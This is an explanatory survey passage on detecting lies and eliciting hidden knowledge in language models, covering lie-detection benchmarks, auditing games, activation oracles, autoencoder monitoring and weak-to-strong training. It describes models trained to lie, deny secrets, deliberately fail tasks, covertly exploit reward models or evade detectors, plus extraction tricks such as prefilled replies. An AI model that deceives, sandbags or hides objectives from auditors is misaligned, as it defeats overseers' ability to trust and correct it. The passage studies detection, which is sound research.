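The usual way of labelling lies compares a model's answers in two contexts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the rule for one part of Liars' Bench, a widely used benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The rule assumes that the instructions changed only what the model said.

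In an earlier version of another part of Liars' Bench, the prompts asked a multiple-choice biology question and warned that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon. Smith and colleagues tried this version on Gemma 3 27B, which often gave a wrong answer and then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, behavior closer to refusing than to lying.

Researchers considered labelling responses as honest or deceptive based on the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. When a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is fairly reliable. But a detector developed with these labels may recognise only deceit that the model puts into words, because any unspoken deceit is labelled as honest.

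### Benchmark results in 2026

Detectors often fail when the kind of lie changes. Kretschmar and colleagues found accuracy near chance in many parts of Liars' Bench, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* adds that the failures are worst when the transcript contains no evidence of the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters who assert falsehoods. It attributes the differences between the probes mainly to their training data, and notes that several probes described as deception probes were in effect trained on lie-detection data.

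Cooney and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison so far. For prompted lies, they used general-knowledge questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four tended to do better on more capable models.

Cooney and colleagues then fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen to hide behaviours such as deliberately failing at maths. Other researchers had already trained models to lie, but when Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. For their own 13 models, they kept only replies where the chain of thought showed the hidden belief and the final answer denied it.

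The detectors included a new probe, Did-You-Lie. To use it, researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations at the "yes" or "no". The probe's training data includes examples from models told to lie and then confess, and from models told to lie and keep denying it. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.50.

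| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On lies that models had been trained to tell, the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still scored a lie above an honest reply three times in four, but its yes-or-no classifications were almost useless. The researchers had set the threshold for classifying replies on ordinary conversations, and it evidently no longer suited these models. Someone with labelled examples of the new lies could reset the threshold, but an auditor looking for unknown lies wouldn't have such examples.

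Fine-tuning didn't always cause the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts instead of fine-tuning to produce one of the hidden behaviours, the Did-You-Lie probe worked well, at 0.85, but the other two detectors in the table were already close to chance.

The fourth detector, another language model that read the chain of thought, did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had chosen those lies because the chain of thought revealed them. They acknowledge this bias and a more general circularity behind it. Researchers can't prove that a model secretly believes something unless they have already detected its lie another way, so they can test detectors only on lies that some method can detect.

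None of these models had learned to evade the detectors. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tries to detect knowledge that a model won't reveal, and its tests included a model that had learned to evade detection. Training could defeat the method, which is enough to rule it out by the worst-case standard. The paper recommends using it as one signal among several in an audit.

### What a perfect lie detector would leave open

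Even a perfect detector of a model's intent to mislead would not catch every false answer. Suppose the diamond is gone and the SmartVault's owner asks whether it is there. The human simulator says yes, and the detector correctly does not flag the answer, because the simulator does not intend to mislead. Asking the model about its honesty wouldn't help either. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a questioner asks a model of this kind whether it is now completely honest, and it says yes.

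A more powerful kind of perfect detector would flag any answer that conflicts with what the system has worked out, regardless of where in the network that information is or what the system intends. The owner could ask a yes-or-no question and reverse the answer whenever the detector went off. Smith and colleagues suggest interrogating models in roughly this way. For plain questions like the one about the diamond, this would be as good as having the direct translator.

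But building that detector would require solving the original problem. It would have to find what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and match it to an English sentence, as the direct translator does. Training it on labelled lies would bring back the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator, because people can label an answer as a lie only when they can tell that it is false. Ontology mismatch would also remain an obstacle.

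A detector of intent would still be valuable against a system that could answer truthfully but deliberately doesn't. Christiano and colleagues thought ELK might have a second main difficulty besides ontology mismatch, because training could produce a model that runs its own search or pursues its own goals. Such a model might well lie deliberately. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for cases like this. The stronger is that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G", with at least 95% confidence, in a formal argument that a system is safe. They judge this far out of reach. The weaker is that a detector helps auditors find undesirable behaviour alongside other tools, and for that it doesn't matter much whether it responds to lying or to misbehaviour in general. They don't cite the 2021 report, though their references include a later paper with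 "eliciting latent knowledge" in its title.

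## Uncovering secrets and hidden objectives planted in models

A lie detector may show that a model is hiding something, but not what it is hiding. In 2025 several research groups began to test ways to uncover the hidden information. They train a model to keep a secret or pursue a hidden aim, and an auditor, either a person or another language model, tries to discover it. Because they planted the secret themselves, they can check the auditor's answer. Researchers call the altered model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model text and read its replies, while one with white-box access can also examine its activations and weights.

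### A word the model must not say

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, based their set-up on the party game Taboo. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each with its own secret word. The training conversations contain hints about the word and wrong guesses by users, but never the word, so the model has to infer it from what the hints have in common. The model also learns not to confirm the word, even when a user guesses it.

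A model that gives good hints about a smile presumably represents "smile" somewhere, and the white-box methods look for that representation. The last step of a language model turns its final activations into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer, which gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. In one of the models, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, though the model never wrote the word. The researchers averaged each word's probability at layer 32 over each reply, removed the words the model had written, and guessed the most probable of the rest. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a set of about 16,000. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept.

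| Method | Access | Word found in at least one of ten tries | Correct over all tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | Black-box | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts written to trick the model | Black-box | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, before the game | Black-box | 15% | 2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, after three rounds | Black-box | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | Black-box | 95% | 54.5% |
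| Logit lens, one guess | White-box | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | White-box | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | White-box | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | White-box | 55% | 35% |

The white-box tools beat direct questions and trick prompts, but a language model that only read the hints found more of the words. Cywiński and colleagues gave that result little weight because a model concealing an objective wouldn't give clues to it. This is reasonable, but the experiment still contains no case where looking inside the model was necessary. The 75% for the logit lens is also generous, since five guesses on each of ten replies can add up to fifty different words.

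### Three kinds of secret and a new name

Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two other kinds of secret to the word game. In the first, a version of Llama 3.3 70B receives an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The instruction might be to answer in the style of a telegram. The model follows it but won't reveal it. In the second, a model learns the user's gender from training questions whose best answer depends on it. When asked how much iron the user needs, the version trained for a woman gives 18 mg a day and the version trained for a man gives 8 mg. Both deny knowing the user's gender.

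The auditor is a smaller language model that receives one question, one reply and any output from an elicitation method. It is told what kind of secret to look for. The following table covers questions that ask for the secret directly. The figures for the coded instruction are similarity scores for the best of five guesses, and the others are percentages of correct guesses. Random guessing would score 50% on gender.

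| What the auditor receives besides the question | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Words from the logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words whose embeddings resemble the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| The model's completion of a reply that the auditor began | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
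| The model's completion of the user's side of the conversation | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

To decide which features to describe to the auditor, the researchers couldn't just take the most active ones, because some features are active on almost any text. They gave each feature *f* the score

(average activation of *f*) × log(1/*d*),

where *d* is the share of ordinary text on which *f* is active. With natural logarithms, the second factor is 0.69 for a feature active half of the time and 6.9 for one active a thousandth of the time. The common feature therefore has to be ten times as active as the rare one to get the same score.

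Black-box methods clearly worked best for uncovering the coded instruction and the user's gender. The researchers took the idea of having the model write the user's side of the conversation from earlier work, which had suggested that fine-tuning ties secrecy to the model's role as an assistant. If so, the model may reveal the secret when it writes as someone else.

Every method had very little success on the word game. When a user demands the word, the model can refuse without representing it internally, so in most conversations the activations may contain little trace of it. When the user asked for a hint instead, the logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42.1% to 84.0%. The same readings from an unaltered Gemma lowered it to 19.4%, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. But on ordinary questions accompanied by a coded instruction, the auditor did worse with two of the four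 white-box methods than with the reply alone.

The white-box results were better in an earlier draft, for which the researchers had trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversation. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the white-box methods "unrealistically effective" on the word game. For the revised version, the researchers added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related material. The paper from May 2025 mentions no such precaution, so its white-box scores may be too high for the same reason.

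The later paper also renamed the problem. Cywiński and colleagues dropped "eliciting latent knowledge" from the title and wrote instead about secret elicitation, defined as "discovering knowledge that an AI possesses but does not explicitly verbalize". They gave no reason for the change, and they cited neither the 2021 report nor their own May paper. The May paper does cite the report, but it already refers to "hidden" and "secret" knowledge. The new name describes the experiments better, because knowledge can be latent without being concealed, and the researchers trained these models to conceal theirs.

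### Audits for a hidden objective

An objective is harder to find than a word, because it shows only as a pattern across many replies. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted one in a language model. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. The researchers invented a set of odd biases, taught the language model that reward models have them, and trained it to exploit some of them without admitting it. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

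Four teams that knew neither the objective nor the training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. With so few teams, the result doesn't show whether skill or access made the difference, but the training data clearly mattered. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), interpretability tools had helped auditors in earlier games of this kind by leading them back to the incriminating data. In practice, such data might be very rare, or the objective might not come from any particular data.

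In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues tried to make an open replication of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, review its own replies honestly. They trained a second "honest persona" into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an auditor can switch on and off. The main model answers with the adapter off, so the trainers can make the persona as suspicious as they like without changing what users see. After the reply, the auditor switches the adapter on, inserts a special marker and asks for a review, which ends in a verdict of pass or fail.

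To train the persona, the researchers needed examples of a model knowingly misbehaving, labeled as such. They gave a model the same task under two sets of background instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the replies and wrote the reviews that the persona learned to imitate. The researchers kept only cases where the fault was real but hard to see from outside. They also wanted the model to have been aware of the fault, but acknowledged that nobody knows what the model was thinking. The familiar problem with labels therefore remains, because the persona learns what an outside judge concluded about the model's knowledge.

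The best version of the persona caught 96.6% of the replies that exploited an invented preference and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. Without the adapter, the altered model admitted none of the exploits. That 0% measures only how often the model confessed, and three of the four human teams had still found the objective. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, given the same replies and no special training, caught 46.1% of the exploits and passed 98.3% of the clean replies. The persona differed from ordinary Llama in its training as a reviewer as well as in what it could know, so the gap between their results doesn't measure hidden knowledge alone.

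The reviews are better evidence. In many of them, the persona named the relevant invented preference, such as that the reward model favors replies that mention a country's population in brackets, which an outside reader could not have known. One version of the persona was still 96.0% accurate overall even though it had no training examples about reward hacking or related faults.

It is less clear where the persona gets this information. In the most accurate versions, the adapter is active while the network reprocesses the whole conversation, so the activations differ slightly from those that produced the reply. When the researchers kept the adapter off until the marker, which gave the persona the original activations, overall accuracy fell to between 84.8% and 87.3%. They suggested that the adapter may need to act on the earlier text to bring out signs of misbehaviour. But the persona may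 also be drawing more on general information about reward models stored in the weights than on the computation behind a particular reply. The SmartVault's owner needs the second kind of information, because they want to know what the predictor inferred about one plan.

### Asking questions about activations

Other researchers train a separate model to read activations and answer in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built such readers from copies of the models they wanted to study. An auditor runs the suspect model on some text and collects activations from one of its layers. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each of these, followed by a question. If **v** is an activation from the suspect model and **h** is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the oracle continues with

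**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ **v** / ‖**v**‖.

The formula rescales **v** to the length of **h** so that activations from different layers are equally strong. It keeps only the direction of **v**, so the oracle can't use any information the suspect model encodes in the length of **v**.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about the background instructions a model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. None of the activations came from fine-tuned models. Even so, the oracle uncovered the secret word from a single question 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the coded instructions it scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier white-box method, but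 still far below the 97% that black-box methods had reached.

Karvonen and colleagues warned that the oracle often guesses wrongly and answers even when it has little evidence. Asking it the same question several times helps filter out wrong guesses. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) gave an oracle a single activation from a word-game model, and it named the secret 46.6% of the time. They then asked ten times and kept an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed. This left an answer in only 19.4% of cases, but 94.3% of those answers were right.

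A more serious problem is text inversion. An oracle can often do well by reconstructing the suspect model's input text and then answering as any outsider who read it would. In the SmartVault example, such an oracle would recover the picture of a diamond from the predictor's activations and report that the diamond is safe. It would be a human simulator, even though it had access to all of the predictor's latent knowledge.

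Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracle could recover knowledge that was absent from the text. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, showed them only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. The oracle's accuracy was about 14% on the open models, compared with about 5% for a model with no training as an oracle, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned open models answered open-ended questions about these facts correctly more than 80% of the time, so the oracle recovered only a small part of the facts those models could state. The researchers suspected that the name alone may not cause the activations to represent the facts clearly.

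Bauer and colleagues tried to discourage text inversion during training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle saw only activations from the first part. This change and three others raised the chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435. The improved oracles still hallucinated often, and in many settings an auditor could learn as much from the written reasoning.

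### Explanations without labels

An activation oracle is trained on questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) removed the need for such questions by training two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a passage of text, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to carry as much of the activation's content as possible.

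Because people don't label the activations, they can't introduce mistaken labels. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being interpretable or faithful. It rewards text from which the other copy can reconstruct the activation, and a person might read that text differently. The copies start out as ordinary language models, which presumably keeps their prose close to normal English. In the group's tests, the explanations became more informative as training went on.

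Anthropic tried these autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts with the autoencoders and in under 3% with other interpretability tools. Even with the autoencoders, the auditor fails too often to certify a model as harmless, though one success is enough to start an investigation.

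The explanations can also be wrong. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. An auditor can catch that kind of error by reading the transcript, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way.

Some researchers look for simpler ways to read a model's internals that need less training. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the originals, and used the differences to help an auditor find planted behaviours. This requires the original model, which an auditor may not have. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous facts seemed to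 hide the facts instead of removing them, so a known procedure can leave secrets in a model that nobody meant to plant.

### How a planted secret differs from the missing diamond

In an auditing game, as in the SmartVault, the person asking can't check the answer. The experimenters can, but in most of these studies they don't tell the auditor what it is. They still make the search easier than it would be for the vault's owner. In the May paper, Cywiński and colleagues read layer 32 because they had seen secret words appear there. In their later paper, they told the auditor what kind of secret to expect. The coded instructions are secret only from a reader who can't decode Base64, and the researchers chose a small auditor that couldn't.

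The models also conceal things differently from a human simulator. Researchers trained them to deny what they know, and the best black-box attacks work by getting around that habit. A human simulator has no such habit, so even if someone began its reply for it or had it write as another character, it could still report what a person watching the camera would believe. The success of these attacks is therefore little evidence that they would work on the vault problem. White-box results are more relevant, because a tool that finds "smile" in a reply that never uses the word has recovered information that isn't in the text, at least if the hints don't give the word away.

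People can immediately understand every secret in these experiments, so the experiments include no ontology mismatch. The secret words are single entries in the model's vocabulary, the only kind of answer the logit lens can produce. The experiments also test few of the ways training could shape a model, because a short, known round of fine-tuning planted each secret. Cywiński and colleagues expected that secrets that arise more naturally might be spread more widely through a network and be harder to extract.

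The methods differ in how much computation they need. The logit lens needs almost none beyond running the model, while training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end processor. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of words or word fragments about each activation, so it is much slower than a reporter that runs in about the same time as the predictor. Of the secrets these methods try to uncover, only the user's gender is a fact about the world. A secret word or a hidden objective is a fact about the model, and the 2021 report distinguished questions about such facts from the question about the diamond.

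Researchers have good reasons to build such simple testbeds. Like Mallen and colleagues with the quirky models, they need a known answer to tell whether a method works. Cywiński and colleagues chose a single word because other groups could easily reproduce the experiment on small models, and they proposed longer secrets, abstract concepts and hidden objectives as later steps. Simple testbeds are also easier to correct. Cywiński and colleagues traced an inflated result in their earlier draft to the training data and rebuilt the models without the flaw, which would be much harder with a large commercial model. And if an auditor who knows to look for a word can't find "gold" with a tool, that tool is unlikely to solve the original ELK problem of telling whether the diamond is still in the vault.

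The reply is a good reason to start with easy cases, but methods that succeed on them may not work on hard ones. The ranking of methods could change if a model's secrecy came from more than light fine-tuning. Ontology mismatch is especially difficult to add to an auditing game, because the experimenters would have to plant knowledge that people have no concepts for and then decide whether the auditor had described it correctly.

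### Monitoring models with nothing planted in them

By 2026 Anthropic was also using activation-to-text tools on models in which nobody had planted a secret. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers used natural language autoencoders to look for thoughts that the models didn't express. One test checked whether Claude would do damage while writing code, such as by deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the autoencoders' explanations showed signs that Claude suspected a test, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations.

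The contrast with real conversations makes it less likely that tests come up in the explanations by chance. But nobody knows the right answers here, so Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many explanations and try to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained why Anthropic needs to look inside its models. Its interpretability team had long sought a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but by December 2026 it had moved much of its effort to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. (Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.) One reason was that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without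 writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch less than it used to. Another reason was that the company needed to find out what models had been thinking when they attacked real computer systems.

In May 2026, Anthropic still considered natural language autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. In December, Lindsey wrote that the concern about thinking that models don't write down made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring.

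## Training strong models to answer beyond their supervision

White-box monitoring reads a model's internals without changing the model. Other researchers fine-tune the model, hoping that its ordinary answers will draw on everything it learned in pre-training, even where the people or labels supervising it are unreliable. They also call this "eliciting", but they usually elicit a capability.

Eliciting a capability means getting a model to do a task as well as it can, while eliciting knowledge, in the sense of the 2021 report, means getting it to output a fact that researchers can't check. The SmartVault's predictor already uses what it has inferred about the theft, which it needs to predict the video, but the owner still doesn't know where the diamond is. Users of a chess program only want good moves, so eliciting its capability is enough. The two goals overlap when the task is to judge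 whether something is true, as it is in many experiments in this area.

### A weak model as the teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the fallible human supervisor with a small language model. The OpenAI team, whose first author had also led the work on contrast-consistent search, fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, errors included. Another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, served as the ceiling and was meant to represent "everything the strong model knows". Their measure of success is

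performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

In a side experiment with images, the teacher was AlexNet, an old classifier that is right 56.6% of the time. A classifier built on a stronger vision model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet and the classifier trained on correct labels, or about 42%. The stronger model had learned from unlabeled images, so it had never seen the answers, whereas the team's language models had probably read similar questions online.

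The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pre-training computation of the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of the best simple addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest teacher | Nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest teacher |
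| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Better results for large students when models of intermediate size passed the labels up in steps |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points more after extra training on the replies without their ratings |

The addition that worked well on language questions is a confidence term in the loss, which rewards the student for making confident predictions even when they differ from the teacher's labels. No addition worked on every task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

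Whether a student model can become more accurate than its teacher depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time. If its errors are random, a student that always gives the true answer matches 70% of the labels, and no other rule can be expected to match more, so training favours the truth. If the errors follow a pattern the student can learn, copying the teacher matches 100% of the labels, so training favours copying. Burns and colleagues tested both cases. With randomly flipped labels, the student became far more accurate than the labels, but when they built the student so that it could reproduce the teacher exactly, it was barely more accurate than the teacher. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise attributes the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective, and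 advises against training the strong student for too long.

### When copying the teacher is easy

Burns and colleagues, citing the 2021 report, compare a student that learns to predict its teacher to a human simulator, where the small teacher model takes the place of the human. They describe ELK as a theoretical problem with worst-case assumptions and present their own set-up as a general way to study "problems like ELK and honesty" by experiment.

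Students copied some of the teacher's errors, since they agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct answers. Surprisingly, larger students copied the teacher's errors less than smaller ones did.

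That trend may not hold when the teacher is a person. Language models become good at predicting what people will say by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, but nothing in GPT-4's pre-training taught it to predict a particular small model. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and tested an extreme case of a teacher that is easy to imitate. They added the weak model's answer to every prompt and asked what the student thought. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term.

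This is the paper's most relevant result for the vault problem. If people fail to notice a theft, they will label the diamond as safe, and a model that can predict its owner's beliefs hardly needs to see that label to reproduce it. The test exaggerates the danger, because a real model has to work out what a person would say, which may be harder than reading it from the prompt.

The set-up goes beyond the second of the five conditions, since the imitator fits the flawed labels better than an honest student does. But the team's wider alignment plan assumes that the concepts people care about will be natural to a future model, and that a model won't be deceptive right after pre-training. The first assumption sets aside ontology mismatch, which the 2021 report treated as the core of the problem.

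### Labels that predict one another

If a supervisor's errors are the danger, one remedy is to do without the supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pre-trained model label a set of examples and then fine-tuned it on its own labels. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the labels that give the highest value of

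*U* = α Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives to label *yᵢ* for example *xᵢ* after reading the other labeled examples, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when each label is easy to guess from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to guess, so the second part counts simple contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked "true".

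The search begins with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it takes an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* rises and may keep it even if *U* falls, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

| Task | With supplied labels | With the model's own labels | CCS probe |
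|---|---|---|---|
| Marking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Marking answers in TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not given |

The supplied labels are correct except in the third row, where each came from a single crowd worker. The results were so close to those from training on correct labels that Wen and colleagues suspected a label leak. They removed the labels from the data file and reran the search, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

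They also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, a reward model learned from those labels, and the assistant learned from the reward model. A reward model used in production for Claude 4 Opus rated this assistant on average as high as one trained with human labels. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code.

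Predicting a blogger's gender from their posts comes closest to a question that people can't answer. Human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so they couldn't have supplied the labels that the model produced on its own. Wen and colleagues could score those labels only because the bloggers had stated their gender. But the annotators did little better than guessing, so they made no consistent error for the model to copy, whereas the vault's owner is confident and consistently wrong. TruthfulQA does contain popular errors, but a model that simulated a well-informed person would also pass that test, because well-informed people know the right answers.

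Wen and colleagues' method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model, so it did no better than chance when they defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. They introduced mutual predictability partly to answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features besides truth are logically consistent. But "what a careful person would say" is also a single concept, and labels that follow it would predict one another very well.

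*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work, which treats the pre-trained model as the best available approximation to the process that produced its data. For a language model, that process is mostly people writing, so an error that people share and repeat consistently could look as coherent as the truth.

Wen and colleagues don't cite the 2021 report. When a reader of the forum post about their paper asked whether this was "an ELK thing", someone replied that it was related and described the target as "some average-case ELK problem". The same person added that the method's usefulness would depend on how well it works when an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

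### Tests without an easy answer

Canavan and colleagues, whose tests on political claims showed that prominent features can distract probes, also measured how well methods cope with distraction in maths problems. They gave models pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and said in the prompt that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Similar changes to punctuation or verb tense did much less harm, so a stated opinion seems to be an unusually strong distraction. The methods tested included one that is similar to Wen and colleagues' search but needs less compute, and none that fine-tunes the model.

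Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much simpler methods do nearly as well as the search. With about 2,000 training examples, repeated fine-tuning with one of these methods closed 91 to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. With about 30,000, the advantage of correct labels grew, probably because so much training teaches the model something new as well as eliciting what it already knows. This is a problem for any measure that uses a model trained on correct labels to represent what the model already knew. The researchers saw no strong reason to expect these techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge, and the techniques might fail wherever a consistent and prominent human belief is wrong.

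In April 2026 Daniel Filan's *My unsupervised elicitation challenge* asked readers who knew no Ancient Greek, and so couldn't check the answers, to get Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from an early chapter of a textbook. The model chose suitable words but left some of their accents unchanged where the neighbouring words required a change. Filan had good evidence that it knew the rules, because when he translated the passage into English and had the model translate it back, it got every accent right.

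Filan reports in *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* that he received just over 20 entries, and that none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most participants had the model check its own work, or produce many attempts and choose the best. Filan's impression was that these approaches did worse on average than simply pasting in the exercise. About a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which solved the exercise in one attempt when it was allowed to reason first.

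LessWrong's page on eliciting latent knowledge lists the challenge, which meets the first of the five conditions unusually well. But Filan describes the result as an alignment failure that is also a "capabilities failure", and it disappeared with a more capable model. There is no reason to expect greater capability to fix a human simulator, which would only get better at predicting what people believe. Filan's guess at the cause is closer to the 2021 problem. He suggests that Opus 4.6 may have been writing as an English speaker learning Greek, for whom the accents are hard, though he didn't know how anyone could test this.

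### Naming a better judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, by Harris, Corra and colleagues, makes use of a model's imitation of its supervisor, which the other approaches try to prevent. They describe the direct translator and the human simulator much as the 2021 report does, and propose telling the model during training what sort of evaluator its feedback comes from. If the model learns to give each evaluator the answers that evaluator would reward, users can describe an ideal evaluator to it after training, and it should answer accordingly.

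In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers, each labelled with one of four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then gave the model the label "unbiased", which it had not seen in training. Another model judged 64.8% of its paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The original Llama, without the slanted training, scored 82.0% when given the same instruction. Although the original model also refused more often, the comparison suggests that the labels limited the damage from the slanted data without undoing it. The judge and the model that wrote the training answers were both versions of Claude, so the judge may have favoured a familiar style.

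The second experiment uses a task with a right answer. A user offers a solution to a one-digit addition, and Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether it is correct. Rejecting a wrong solution earns a reward of 1, while agreeing with it earns *s*, the evaluator's "suggestibility". In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt stated it as a percentage. When tested with a suggestibility of 0%, the model had a wrongful agreement rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% without labels, and an accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. These are averages over nine runs, and in three of them training did not remove the original model's tendency to agree.

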